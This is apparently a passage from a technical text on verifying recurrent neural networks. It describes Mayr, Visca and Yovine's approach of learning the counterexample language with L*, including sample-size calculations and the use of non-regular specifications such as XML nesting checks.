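In *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine proposed another way to combine learning with checking. Their method is meant for networks whose weights and code must stay private, and it addresses the difficulty of finding real counterexamples when a learned model fails its check. It directly learns the set of counterexamples, L(R) \ L(A), instead of learning the network's language and comparing it with the specification. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a word that the specification forbids.

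With L* as described above, this method begins almost exactly like the random test. For the network that accepts everything and the rule against ten opening b's, the empty word, a and b are not counterexamples, so the first hypothesis is a one-state DFA that rejects every word. Only a counterexample can refute it. The first equivalence query draws 16,588 words at ε = γ = 0.0005, and if none is a counterexample, μ is below ε with the usual confidence. In that case, the method uses three membership queries and 1,386 sampled words more than the zero-counterexample test.

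Once a counterexample appears, the random test stops, while the learner goes on to describe the errors. In the example, the learner can use the endings of the counterexample to learn a DFA that accepts exactly the words beginning with ten b's, which gives a developer much more information than one random word. If the errors follow no simple pattern, the DFA may grow large or include words that the network handles correctly, so the developer has to run the network on each word taken from the DFA to confirm that it is an error.

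The specification does not have to be a DFA, because the learner uses it only to check whether a given word is permitted. For example, the specification could be a program that checks the nesting of XML tags. A tester could then look for any badly nested document that a network accepts, including those that no DFA can detect. The plain random test can also use such a specification, but the model-checking step of PDV cannot, because it searches the specification's finite set of states.
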